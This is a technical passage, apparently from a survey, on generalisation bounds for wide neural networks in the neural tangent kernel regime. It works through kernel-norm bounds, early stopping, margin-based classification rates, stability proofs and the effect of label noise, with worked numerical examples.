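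Uniform convergence applies to a class fixed before anyone sees the data, but the radius √(y·H⁻¹y) depends on the labels. The proof therefore considers balls of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to order √(n/λ_min), which the radius cannot exceed for any labels. It applies the Rademacher theorem to all of them at once and uses the smallest ball that contains the trained network. Rounding the radius up adds at most √(2/n) to the bound. Covering all the balls adds the logarithm of their number, which is why the last term of the theorem depends on λ_min.

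After enough training steps, the training loss is at most 1/√n. Twice the complexity is at most √(2 y·H⁻¹y/n) + 4/√n. The last term of the theorem's bound includes both the 1/√n and the 4/√n.

### Stopping before convergence

In this proof, the residual at the end of training bounds the training loss, and the residuals accumulated during training determine how far the weights move. Training to convergence eliminates the training loss but moves the weights the most, while stopping earlier leaves some training loss but moves them less.

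Both terms have a closed form in the linearised dynamics, where the residual is exactly (I − ηH)^k y. The test loss is zero for an exact fit and changes no faster than the prediction, so the training loss is at most the average of |rᵢ(k)|, which is at most ‖r(k)‖/√n. For the movement, the accumulated residual along the eigenvector vᵢ is a finite geometric series:

η Σ_{j<k} (1 − ηλᵢ)^j (vᵢ·y) = (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^k) (vᵢ·y) / λᵢ.

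Squaring this and multiplying by λᵢ gives the contribution of vᵢ to the squared distance. The bound for a network stopped at step k is therefore

test loss ≤ ‖r(k)‖/√n + √( (2/n) Σᵢ (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^k)² (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ ) + C √( log(n/(λ_min δ)) / n ),

with ‖r(k)‖² = Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)^(2k) (vᵢ·y)². Arora and colleagues did not state this version, although their proof passes through the same sum over eigenvectors. They then replace the factor (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)^k)² by 1, which loses nothing at convergence but a good deal before it.

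The factor matters most for the slow directions. While ηkλᵢ is small, a direction adds only about (ηk)² λᵢ (vᵢ·y)² to the sum, which is small when λᵢ is small. The contribution reaches (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ, which is large when λᵢ is small, only once the network has fitted the direction. The balls in the proof do not depend on k, so the inequality holds for every k at once. One can compute the right-hand side for every k from the labels and the kernel matrix, without training the network, and then stop training at the k where it is lowest.

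### An example with 1,000 points

Suppose n = 1,000, the labels are ±1, and the kernel matrix has one eigenvalue of 300 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.2. The eigenvalues add up to about 500, as they must, since the trace of H∞ is n/2. The squared length of the label vector is 1,000. Suppose that 95% of it lies along the top eigenvector and the other 5% is spread over the rest. Then

y·H⁻¹y = 950/300 + 50/0.2 = 3.2 + 250 = 253,

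and the main term of the theorem is √(2 × 253/1,000) = 0.71. The 5% of the labels in slow directions accounts for almost all of it. If the labels are random instead, the expected squared projection onto every eigenvector is 1, the sum is about 4,995, and the main term is 3.2.

Now suppose training stops at ηk = 0.1. The step size can be at most 1/300, so this takes at least 30 steps. By then the network has fitted the top direction completely but only about 2% of each slow one. The residual gives a training-loss term of 0.22, and the movement term is 0.08.

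| Labels | Stopping time | Training-loss term | Movement term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on the top eigenvector | convergence | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 95% on the top eigenvector | ηk = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Random | convergence | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Random | ηk = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 1.04 |

For the structured labels, the sum stays near 0.30 for any ηk between about 0.02 and 0.3, so the stopping time does not need fine tuning. As ηk increases further, the sum rises steadily towards 0.71. For the random labels, the sum never falls below 1, no matter how early training stops.

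The theorem's last term adds to these figures, and with 1,000 examples it is not small. Even for an infinitely wide network whose initial output is zero, the proof adds √(2/n), or 0.04, for rounding up the radius. The deviation term adds another 0.21, for about 71 balls and a 1% chance of an unrepresentative sample. The full bound is then about 0.96 at convergence and 0.55 with early stopping. Since the loss cannot exceed 1, the bound at convergence is almost vacuous, even though 95% of the labels' squared length lies along a single direction.

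The trace of H is n/2, which gives a lower bound on the main term for any data set with ±1 labels. No eigenvalue can exceed n/2, so y·H⁻¹y is at least 2 and the main term is at least 2/√n, or 0.06 for 1,000 examples. For random labels, the expected value of y·H⁻¹y is the sum of the reciprocals 1/λᵢ. Because the eigenvalues add up to n/2, that sum is at least 2n, which corresponds to a main term of at least 2. The bound is therefore vacuous for typical random labels whatever the inputs are, as it should be, since no method can predict random labels better than chance.

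### Functions the network provably learns

If the labels come from a function g, the bound goes to zero with more data as long as y·H⁻¹y stays below some number M that does not depend on n. Reaching a test loss of ε then takes of order (M + log(1/δ))/ε² examples. Arora and colleagues proved this for powers of a linear function. If yᵢ = α(β·xᵢ)^p, where p is 1 or an even number, then

√(y·H⁻¹y) ≤ 3p |α| ‖β‖^p.

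The constants come from the power series of the kernel. With z = x·x′, the formula for the infinite-width kernel becomes

K = z/4 + z²/(2π) + z⁴/(12π) + …,

in which every coefficient is positive. Under a kernel c·z^p alone, the function (β·x)^p has norm at most ‖β‖^p/√c, and adding further terms with positive coefficients to a kernel can only lower a function's norm. The coefficient 1/4 thus gives √(y·H⁻¹y) ≤ 2|α|‖β‖ for linear functions. For even powers the proof gives √(2π)(p − 1)|α|‖β‖^p, and the constant 3p covers both cases.

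For a linear function with ‖β‖ = 1, the weights move at most 2 in total, and the main term of the bound is at most √(8/n). That is 0.09 for 1,000 examples and 0.03 for 10,000, whatever the input dimension. For the square of the same function, the main term is at most √(4π/n), or 0.11 for 1,000 examples.

Sums of learnable functions are also learnable, because the distance for a sum of two label vectors is at most the sum of the two distances. This covers every quadratic function x·Ax, with M of the order of the square of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A, and also functions with an infinite series of even powers. One is cos(β·x) − 1, for which √(y·H⁻¹y) is at most 3‖β‖ sinh‖β‖. (The paper omits the square in M for both.) The hyperbolic sine grows exponentially, so the guarantee needs much more data for functions that oscillate faster, although all of them count as learnable. If the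 function is halved to keep its labels between −1 and 1, the main term is guaranteed to be below 1 from 7 examples on when ‖β‖ = 1, but only from about 620,000 when ‖β‖ = 5.

Arora and colleagues also compared their condition with that of Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2018), who had proved that similar networks learn a class of very smooth functions. The function z·arctan(z/2), with z = β·x and ‖β‖ at most 1, meets the condition of Arora and colleagues but not the earlier one, which multiplies the j-th term of the series by a factor that grows exponentially in j and depends on the target error.

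Odd powers from the cube upwards are missing from the list, and a better proof could not add them, because a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no biases cannot represent them at any width. Since max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2, such a network always computes a linear function plus an even function, one that takes the same value at x and −x. The cube of β·x, for example, cannot be written this way.

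### Mixing random labels into real data

The functions proved learnable are simple ones, such as polynomials, and image labels do not come in that form. Arora and colleagues therefore tested the measure on the same two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR that they had used to study training speed, with 2,000 validation images each. They replaced the labels of a random portion of the training and test images with fair coin tosses, trained the same network as before until the squared loss converged, and repeated this for different portions. On both data sets, the measure √(2 y·H⁻¹y/n) clearly separated true labels from random ones. It rose with the share of random labels and nearly followed the trend of the test error, whether measured as absolute error or as misclassifications.

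The experiment supports the ranking of label sets, but a large part of the agreement is built into the design. If a fraction q of the test labels are coin tosses, no classifier can have an expected error rate below q/2, so the test error has to rise with q. The measure has to rise as well. When each label is random with probability q, the expected value of y·H⁻¹y is

(1 − q)² T + (1 − (1 − q)²) Σᵢ 1/λᵢ,

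where T is its value for the true labels. This increases with q whenever T is smaller than the value for purely random labels. The empirical finding is that T is much smaller for real images, which the theorem by itself does not guarantee. The experiment varies only the labels, so it cannot show whether the measure would rank different architectures or different data sets correctly. The width was also far below what the theorem requires.

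### The initial output of the network

The bound contains the labels y, but gradient descent fits the initial residual r(0) = y − u(0), so the theorem requires a κ small enough to make u(0) negligible. The initial output on an input of length 1 has a standard deviation of κ/√2. In the 1,000-point example with δ = 0.01, λ_min δ/n is 2 × 10⁻⁶. A κ of this size multiplies the required width by 2.5 × 10¹¹, because the width contains a factor κ⁻².

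Alternatively, one can keep the initial output and put r(0) in the bound. The same derivation then gives a distance of √(r(0)·H⁻¹r(0)), and the initial function adds nothing to the complexity of the ball because it is fixed. In the linearised dynamics, the main term of the theorem becomes √(2 r(0)·H⁻¹r(0)/n) for any κ. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) also derives a quadratic form in the initial residual for general deep networks, with a matrix averaged over the whole course of training. With a fixed kernel, this gives a bound similar in form to that of Arora and colleagues.

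The random signs make the initial outputs average to zero, so r(0)·H⁻¹r(0) exceeds y·H⁻¹y on average by the expected value of u(0)·H⁻¹u(0), which is at most κ²n/(2λ_min). In the 1,000-point example, κ = 0.01 adds at most 0.25 on average to a value of 253, so the initial weights could be thousands of times larger than the theorem's condition suggests without noticeably increasing it. With κ = 1, the average increase could be as large as 2,500.

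*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) shows that a large initial output worsens generalisation in fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, in the infinite-width limit with standard Gaussian initial weights. For inputs of dimension 2 or more, the random initial function of such a network is too rough to belong to the kernel's RKHS, and the network has to learn the target minus this function. Its squared error therefore falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension, even if the target is smooth and training stops at the best moment. At that rate, halving the error for d = 100 would take about 20 billion times as much data. Networks with standard initial weights do much better in practice, which Chen, Li and Lin take as a sign that kernel theory may not fully explain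 their performance.

Symmetric initialisation avoids both problems. It extends the cancelling pairs of neurons in the machine-checked convergence proof to whole networks. Two copies of the network start with identical weights, and the output is (f₁ − f₂)/√2. The tangent kernel is the average of the two copies' kernels, so at initialisation it equals the kernel of a single copy. The initial output is zero, so the initial residual equals y, and κ can be 1 without making the bound worse.

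In July 2020, Kim, Lozano and Yang argued in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* that the theorem's small initial scale would prevent the trained network from fitting the labels. The theorem requires κ to shrink as n grows, and they argued that the trained network's output would then shrink to zero as well. They withdrew the paper on 6 August. In the withdrawal notice, they reported an error in the proof of one of their lemmas and said that the original authors were correcting a lemma on which one of the paper's theorems relied.

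The objection is also wrong, because the trained network's output comes from the changes in its weights, not from their initial values. The tangent features of a ReLU neuron depend on whether the neuron is active, not on the length of its weight vector, so neither the kernel nor the distance √(y·H⁻¹y) that the weights travel depends on κ. For a linear function with ‖β‖ = 1, that distance is at most 2. If a million neurons share a distance of 2 evenly, each moves 0.002. The output adds up a million such changes, each scaled by 1/1,000, and 1,000,000 × 0.002/1,000 = 2, which is enough to fit labels of size 1. If κ multiplied the network's output instead of its initial weights, the weights would have to move 1/κ times as far, but each neuron would still move only slightly in a wide enough network.

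A smaller κ does make neurons switch on or off more easily, but the factor κ⁻² in the theorem's condition on the width already accounts for this.

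## 2019 to 2025: classification, deep networks and faster rates

The bound of Arora and colleagues covers a network with one hidden layer and the squared loss. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss instead, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes. With labels y = ±1 it is

ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = y f(x).

The number z is positive when the network classifies x correctly. The loss falls towards zero as z grows but never reaches it, so gradient descent cannot reach an exact fit, and the outputs keep growing as long as training continues. The residual equation also loses its simple form, because each example's contribution to the gradient is now scaled by −ℓ′(z) = 1/(1 + e^z), which is not linear in the output. As a result, the components along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix no longer shrink independently. For classification, theorists therefore ask how far the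 weights must move to make the loss small.

### A margin in place of the smallest eigenvalue

Suppose that some direction v of length 1 in weight space satisfies

yᵢ ⟨∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), v⟩ ≥ γ for every training example i.

The number γ is the tangent-kernel margin, the distance by which a linear classifier on the tangent features separates the two classes. If the linearised network starts with output zero and its weights move a distance B along v, every z rises to at least γB and every loss falls to at most e^(−γB). Moving the weights a distance of log(1/ε)/γ is therefore enough to bring every loss down to ε or below. With γ = 0.1, that distance is about 69 for a loss of 0.001 and 138 for a loss of 0.000001.

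The best margin is at least 1/√(y·H⁻¹y). Fitting labels of ±1 exactly takes a movement of length √(y·H⁻¹y) and gives every example z = 1, so rescaling that movement to length 1 gives every example z = 1/√(y·H⁻¹y). For two inputs 60 degrees apart, the margin is 0.58 with equal labels and 0.41 with opposite ones. At 10 degrees, the margin with opposite labels falls to 0.13.

So a positive smallest eigenvalue guarantees a positive margin, but the converse is false. For example, two identical inputs with the same label make the smallest eigenvalue zero without reducing the margin. The smallest eigenvalue also tends to zero as the sample grows, whereas the same positive margin can hold for a whole distribution.

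Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, bounded the tangent-kernel margin for several kinds of labels. If a linear classifier on the raw inputs has margin γ₀, the tangent-kernel margin is at least γ₀/2. If the labels are coin tosses, then with probability 0.9 the margin is at most 1/√(20n), or about 0.002 for 10,000 examples. Like y·H⁻¹y, the margin distinguishes true labels from random ones. Their theorems use a stricter margin, which limits each neuron to at most a 1/√m share of the separating direction. This margin is at most the ordinary one and at least its square.

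### Deep networks and one pass through the data

Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, proved a bound for ReLU networks of any depth L with all layers trained. They used stochastic gradient descent, computing each step from one new example instead of the whole sample, so n steps use each of n examples once. The procedure outputs one of the n intermediate networks, chosen at random.

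The theorem compares this network with the linear models on its initial gradients, f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), Δ⟩, where the change Δ in each layer has length at most R/√m. (In their scaling the gradients have length of order √m, so R plays the part of the distance B.) If the width is at least of order n⁷ times a polynomial in R and L, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights and the sample,

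expected test error ≤ 4 × (lowest average training loss among these linear models) + O( LR/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n) ).

The test error is the misclassification rate, and the expectation is over the random choice of network. A larger R allows more linear models and lowers the first term, but it raises the second.

The proof does not use uniform convergence. It rests on a technique called online-to-batch conversion:

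1. *Near-convexity.* Close to the initial weights the network is almost linear in its weights. The logistic loss is convex, so the loss on each example is almost convex in the weights.
2. *Cumulative loss.* Let θ* be any weights in the allowed region. A gradient step on example i changes the squared distance to θ* by −2η⟨∇ℓᵢ, θᵢ − θ*⟩ + η²‖∇ℓᵢ‖². Near-convexity makes the inner product at least ℓᵢ(θᵢ) − ℓᵢ(θ*), up to a small error. Summing over n steps, the total loss of the moving network exceeds the total loss of θ* by at most ‖θ₁ − θ*‖²/(2η) + (η/2) Σ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖². A step size of order R/(m√n) balances the two parts, and each is then of order LR√n.
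3. *Fresh examples.* The weights before step i depend only on examples 1 to i − 1. The network's mistake or success on example i is therefore an honest test of those weights. Averaged over n steps, these tests differ from the true test errors by at most √(2 log(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. *Random choice.* The expected test error of a randomly chosen intermediate network is the average of the n test errors, which steps 2 and 3 have just bounded.

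However, the guarantee covers only a single pass through the data, while practical training makes many, and it applies to a network chosen at random from those produced during training, not to the final one.

Cao and Gu also put the bound in kernel form. Let Θ be the infinite-width kernel matrix with all layers trained. For any targets ỹ with ỹᵢyᵢ ≥ 1, the test error is at most of order L √(ỹ·Θ⁻¹ỹ/n), up to logarithms. Setting ỹ = y gives the quantity of Arora and colleagues with an extra factor L. Choosing the best ỹ tightens the bound to order L/(γ√n), where γ is the largest margin under this kernel, because the smallest possible value of ỹ·Θ⁻¹ỹ is 1/γ².

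### Widths that grow with the logarithm of n

With 10,000 examples, a width of n⁷ means 10²⁸ neurons. Ji and Telgarsky showed that the network doesn't need to be this wide if the data have a margin γ. For the shallow network of the earlier sections, trained by ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss, a width of order (log(n/δ) + log²(1/ε))/γ⁸ is enough to reach a training loss of ε.

The earlier proofs needed all n eigenvalues of the kernel matrix to stay away from zero. This proof only needs the separating direction to keep its margin on each example, which it does as long as few neurons switch on or off for that example. The chance that any one example has an unusually large share of neurons near their switching points falls exponentially with the width, so increasing the width by a factor of log n is enough to cover all n examples.

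The logistic loss also helps, because the factor −ℓ′(z), which scales each example's gradient, is never larger than the loss itself. The gradients therefore shrink as the training loss falls, and the distance any neuron moves stays below a bound of order log(1/ε)/(γ²√m). The proof needs this bound to be at most γ²/16, which is why the required width contains a factor of γ⁻⁸.

For the network with the lowest training loss during the run, the probability of error on a new input is then at most

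2ε + 16 (√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε)) / (γ²√n) + 6 √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The bound is of order 1/(γ²√n), but its explicit constants make the result much weaker in practice. With γ = 0.1, n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the middle term of the bound is 184 and the width must be about 9 × 10¹⁴. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 50 billion examples.

Ji and Telgarsky's proof relies on the output of their shallow network being proportional to the scale of its trained weights, which is false for a deep network with all layers trained. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) does not need this property. If the linear approximation of the network is off by e on some example, the near-convexity inequality is off by at most −ℓ′(z)·e, which is no more than ℓ(z)·e. The error is thus at most a fraction e of the loss, so a constant e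 of 1/8 is small enough. In Cao and Gu's proof the error adds to the loss, so it has to be as small as the target loss. The change reduces the required width for deep ReLU networks to order L²²/γ⁸, up to logarithms. The theorem also tolerates a fraction ρ of training examples that violate the margin, which adds a term of order ρ/γ to the training loss bound.

### From 1/√n to 1/n

Ji and Telgarsky's test bound falls like 1/√n because it uses uniform convergence for a loss that may change as fast as the prediction does. A well-trained classifier, however, makes predictions where the logistic loss is almost flat. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) had already shown how to use this flatness to prove faster rates.

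Take a loss that is never negative and whose second derivative never exceeds s. For the logistic loss, s = 1/4. If the loss has slope g at some point, then moving a distance g/s downhill lowers it by at least g²/(2s). The result cannot be negative, so the loss must have been at least g²/(2s) to begin with. A small loss therefore forces a small slope. (The paper states this as a slope of at most √(4s × loss).)

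In the Rademacher bound the slope multiplies the complexity R of the predictors. Near a solution with low training loss, the slope is at most of order √(training loss), which suggests

generalisation gap ≲ √(training loss) · R + R².

Srebro and colleagues proved this inequality, up to logarithms and terms for the confidence level, for all functions in the class at once by bounding the complexity of only those functions whose training loss is below a given level. With R = 0.1, the inequality allows a gap of about 0.06 when the training loss is 0.25 and about 0.011 when it is 0.0001. When the training loss is near zero, the R² term dominates. Because R is of order B/√n for weights that move a distance B, the gap is then of order B²/n.

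Smoothness matters because, for a loss with a kink such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), the gap can stay at order 1/√n even when some function in the class has zero loss.

With γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate 1/(γ²√n) equals 1, which is vacuous, and the rate 1/(γ²n) equals 0.01. The smooth-loss theorem accounts for only part of this improvement. Ji and Telgarsky remarked that it would turn their bound into one of order 1/(γ⁴n), which is still 1 in this example. Their estimate of the complexity R allows every neuron to move as far as any single neuron can, which gives R of order 1/(γ²√n). The weights as a whole move only a distance of order 1/γ, and using that distance would give R = 1/(γ√n) = 0.1 and R² = 0.01.

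*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, by Li, Lei, Guo and Ying, reports that Lei, Wang, Ying and Zhou (2026) proved the 1/(γ²n) rate for shallow ReLU networks through a tighter estimate of this kind. The figure of 0.01 shows how the bound scales but is not a guarantee for 10,000 examples, because the smooth-loss theorem also multiplies R² by log³ n, which is 781 here, and by a constant that Srebro and colleagues show only to be below 100,000.

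Ji and Telgarsky proved the faster rate for stochastic gradient descent in 2019, using an inequality that accounts for variance in the online-to-batch step. A network that rarely errs has a small variance in its errors, so its average error over n fresh examples deviates from the expected error by order 1/n instead of 1/√n. Their single-pass bound is of order 1/(γ²n), and Chen and colleagues obtained L²/(γ²n) for deep networks in the same way. Later work extended the rate to gradient descent that reuses the same sample at every step.

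The dependence on γ cannot be improved in general for the tangent kernel. Ji and Telgarsky considered the noisy 2-XOR distribution, in which the label of a d-dimensional input depends on two coordinates and the other coordinates are random signs. Its margin is at least 1/(60d), so on the order of d² examples are enough to reach a fixed accuracy. Wei and colleagues proved a lower bound showing that any classifier built on the infinite-width tangent kernel needs that many.

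Li, Lei, Guo and Ying trained a shallow ReLU network of 128 neurons on this distribution and measured a test error of about 0.15 d²/n. Substituting the margin γ = 1/(60d) into 1/(γ²n) gives 3,600 d²/n, which is 24,000 times as large. The experiment is a weak test of the rate in n because they fixed d at 6 when they varied n. The distribution then has only 64 points, and a modest sample contains many of them.

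### Stability: a proof without function classes

Algorithmic stability is another way to bound the generalisation gap. It compares a network trained on the sample with a second network trained on the same sample after example i is replaced by a fresh one. The second network was not trained on the original example i, so its expected loss there equals the first network's expected test loss. The expected gap is therefore the second network's expected loss on the original example i minus the first's, averaged over i. If replacing one example hardly changes the trained network, the gap is small, and the proof does not need to specify a class of functions that contains the trained network.

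For gradient descent, the proof compares the two training runs step by step. They start from the same weights, and their gradients share n − 1 of the n examples. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size η is small, a gradient step never moves two points further apart, so only the replaced example can separate the runs. Each step adds at most order η/n times the norm of that example's gradient to the distance between them. For the logistic loss, the gradient norm is at most a constant times the loss. The distance between the runs, and therefore the generalisation gap, is thus at most of order η/n times the training loss summed over all steps.

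The training loss of a neural network is not convex, but Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, showed that for a shallow network of width m its most negative curvature is at most a constant times (training loss)/√m in magnitude. The loss therefore becomes more nearly convex as the network widens and as training proceeds. The distance between two runs can still grow, but over the whole of training it grows by a factor of at most about exp(c η Σ loss/√m), where η is the step size and c is a constant. The sum η Σ loss is of order B², where B is the distance to a good solution, so a width of order B⁴ keeps this factor bounded. With a margin γ, B is of order log(n)/γ, and the required width is of order 1/γ⁴ times a power of log n. After about n steps, the expected test loss is of order 1/(γ²n).

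Curvature is also why the method needs smooth activation functions. Two runs on opposite sides of a ReLU neuron's switching point receive different gradients however close together they are, so a single step can push them apart. Taheri and Thrampoulidis therefore cover functions such as softplus, log(1 + e^u), and exclude ReLU. Their guarantee is for the gap averaged over samples, whereas the Rademacher bounds hold with high probability for a given sample. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) had earlier applied stability to the squared loss, with a width that grows as a power of n. Some later work combines stability with Rademacher complexity to handle a kernel that changes during training.

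Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extended the argument to deep networks. For a small enough step size and T steps their bound is

expected gap ≤ (2.2/n) × expected sum of the training losses over the T steps.

With T = n, the bound is 2.2 times the average training loss during the run, which can be computed from a training log. They compared it with measured gaps for a network with two hidden layers of softplus neurons, trained to separate two classes of MNIST or FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) with 2,000 to 12,000 examples. The bound was non-vacuous and followed the measured test loss closely. The computed value was not a guarantee, because they could not check the theorem's width condition and estimated the expectations from one run. The theorem requires a width of order 1/γ^(6L+4),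 which is 10³⁴ for γ = 0.1 and L = 5.

### The cost of depth

The bound of Taheri and colleagues also contains a factor e^(O(L)), exponential in depth. Such factors come from bounding a network one layer at a time. A random layer can stretch some direction by a constant factor c greater than 1, so L layers might stretch a signal by c^L. Chen and colleagues' test bound for gradient descent is the smaller of two terms:

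- 4^L L² √(m/n)/γ, which matters for narrow networks, and
- L^(3/2)/(γ√n) + L^(11/3)/(γ^(4/3) m^(1/6)), which matters for wide ones.

The summary tables in later papers list only the first bound, which is exponential in L. The second is polynomial in L and is smaller at any width the theorem allows, unless n is enormous. With γ = 0.1 and L = 5, the condition L²²/γ⁸ already requires more than 10²³ neurons.

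With the right scaling, a random ReLU layer almost preserves the length of any one fixed input and stretches only rare directions, so the worst case is far from typical. Li, Lei, Guo and Ying used this to remove the exponential factor for ReLU networks. They first bounded how much the hidden layers change during training for a finite set of inputs, then extended the bound to the whole sphere of inputs with a fine grid. The number of grid points is exponential in both L and the input dimension d, but only its logarithm enters the probability estimate, which adds a factor of d to the required width.

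Near the initial weights, the output then changes at most of order L² times as fast as the weights. The Rademacher complexity is of order L²B/√n, and the smooth-loss theorem squares it, which gives a factor of L⁴. Bounding the loss at the worst possible input contributes another factor of L², so the bound on the test loss, averaged over the training steps, is of order L⁶/(γ²n).

The table gives the main results for data with margin γ, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column uses γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, with L = 5 for deep networks. "SGD" means a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, and "GD" means gradient descent on the full sample.

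| Result | Network and training | Width | Test-error term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Gu | deep ReLU, SGD | n⁷ × polynomial in L and 1/γ | L/(γ√n) | 0.5 |
| Ji and Telgarsky | shallow ReLU, GD | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) | 1 |
| Ji and Telgarsky | shallow ReLU, SGD | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) | 0.01 |
| Chen and colleagues | deep ReLU, GD | L²²/γ⁸ | L^(3/2)/(γ√n) at best | 1.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | deep ReLU, SGD | polynomial in L and 1/γ | L²/(γ²n) | 0.25 |
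| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | shallow smooth, GD | 1/γ⁴ | 1/(γ²n) | 0.01 |
| Taheri and colleagues | deep smooth, GD | 1/γ^(6L+4) | e^(O(L))/(γ²n) | 0.01 × e^(O(L)) |
| Lei and colleagues (2026) | shallow ReLU, GD | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) | 0.01 |
| Li, Lei, Guo and Ying | deep ReLU, GD | L¹⁶d/γ⁸ | L⁶/(γ²n) | 156 |

For five layers, L⁶ is 15,625, which raises the bound from 0.01 to 156. At this margin and sample size, the bound is below 1 only for networks of one or two layers. With L = 5 and γ = 0.1, the faster rate L⁶/(γ²n) gives a smaller bound than Cao and Gu's L/(γ√n) only with nearly a billion examples or more. The rate of Li, Lei, Guo and Ying is optimal in n and γ up to logarithms, but the single-pass result with L² suggests that the power of L comes more from the proof than from the networks.

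### When a classifier stays close to its linearisation

The theorems for gradient descent in the table all have to assume that training stops after a finite number of steps. The distance the weights travel, log(1/ε)/γ, grows without limit as the target loss ε goes to zero, so at any fixed width they eventually leave the region where the network is nearly linear. With the squared loss, a wide enough network stays in that region however long it trains.

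Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, identified two conditions that restore this property for the cross-entropy loss. Either is sufficient for networks with smooth activation functions:

- *A penalty on movement.* Training minimises the loss plus ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² for some β > 0. Gradient flow never increases this total, so ½β‖θ − θ₀‖² can never exceed the initial loss, and the weights stay within a fixed distance of their start.
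- *Targets that give every class a positive probability.* Label smoothing, a common practice, does this by replacing the label "class A" with, say, 90% class A and 10% class B. The loss then has its minimum at a finite output, here log 9 ≈ 2.2, and the outputs stop growing once they reach it.

Under either condition, the outputs of the trained network and its linearisation differ by at most order (log m)^c/√m at all training times and on all inputs, where the constant c depends on the architecture. For the standard cross-entropy loss with smoothed labels, this bound applies to the outputs after subtracting their mean across classes, because adding the same number to every class's output leaves the loss unchanged. These centred outputs determine the predicted probabilities.

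Earlier work had found that the tangent kernel does not stay constant in a network that ends with a softmax, the function that turns outputs into class probabilities. Plenk and colleagues treat the softmax as part of the loss, and the kernel of the outputs before the softmax stays nearly constant. With the penalty, the trained network approximates the function that minimises the training loss plus ½β times the squared RKHS distance from the initial function. The penalty thus limits B, the distance that sets the Rademacher complexity of the linearised network.

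## 2018 to 2022: noisy labels, vacuous bounds and the dispute over uniform convergence

Most of the bounds so far grow with B, the distance the weights move during training. Label noise increases that distance, because a network that trains to zero loss fits the noise along with the signal. A short calculation shows how much this loosens the bound in the theorem of Arora and colleagues.

### When the bound is informative

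The theorem's main term is √(2 y·H⁻¹y/n), where H is the infinite-width kernel matrix. The loss never exceeds 1, so for labels of ±1 the bound is informative only if y·H⁻¹y is less than n/2. In classification, tossing a coin gives an error rate of 1/2, and a bound below that requires y·H⁻¹y to be less than n/8.

The squared length of a vector of n labels of ±1 is n, so y·H⁻¹y/n is an average of the reciprocals 1/λᵢ, each weighted by the share of the labels' squared length that lies along vᵢ. This average has to be below 1/2. A share s along eigenvectors with eigenvalues of at most λ adds at least s/λ to the average, so s must be below λ/2. In the earlier example with 1,000 points, the slow eigenvalues were 0.2, so less than 10% of the labels' squared length can lie in the slow directions, or less than 2.5% if the bound is to beat a coin toss.

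### The cost of fitting noise

Suppose each label is a true value plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², so that y = g + ξ. On average over the noise,

y·H⁻¹y = g·H⁻¹g + σ² Σᵢ (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

The diagonal entry (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the squared length of the shortest weight change that changes the output on xᵢ by 1 and leaves the outputs on all other training inputs alone. Such a change must be perpendicular to every other feature vector, so its shortest possible length is 1/dᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance from Φᵢ to the span of the other feature vectors. This distance cannot exceed the length of Φᵢ, whose square is K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = 1/2, so every diagonal entry is at least 2. The noise therefore adds at least 2nσ² to y·H⁻¹y, and the main term is at least about 2σ however large the sample.

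More data can make this worse, because a new training input enlarges the span of the other feature vectors, which can shrink the distances dᵢ but never increase them. If every input has a neighbour within 10 degrees, the kernel formula gives (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ of at least 14.8, so the main term is at least 5.4σ.

Flipping each ±1 label with probability p produces noise of variance 4p(1 − p). No classifier can then have an expected error rate below p on labels with the same noise. The table compares this limit with the smallest possible main term.

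| Flipped labels | Lowest possible error rate | Main term, at least | Main term if every input has a neighbour within 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

So the bound is vacuous once about 7% of the labels are wrong, whatever the inputs, and with close neighbours 1% is enough.

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, likewise wrote that the theorem of Arora and colleagues becomes vacuous when the labels contain independent noise, and that Cao and Gu's bound then leaves an excess error of at least a constant. With very little noise and well-separated inputs, the bound of Arora and colleagues can stay below 1, but it does not approach the lowest possible error as n grows.

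### The smallest eigenvalue

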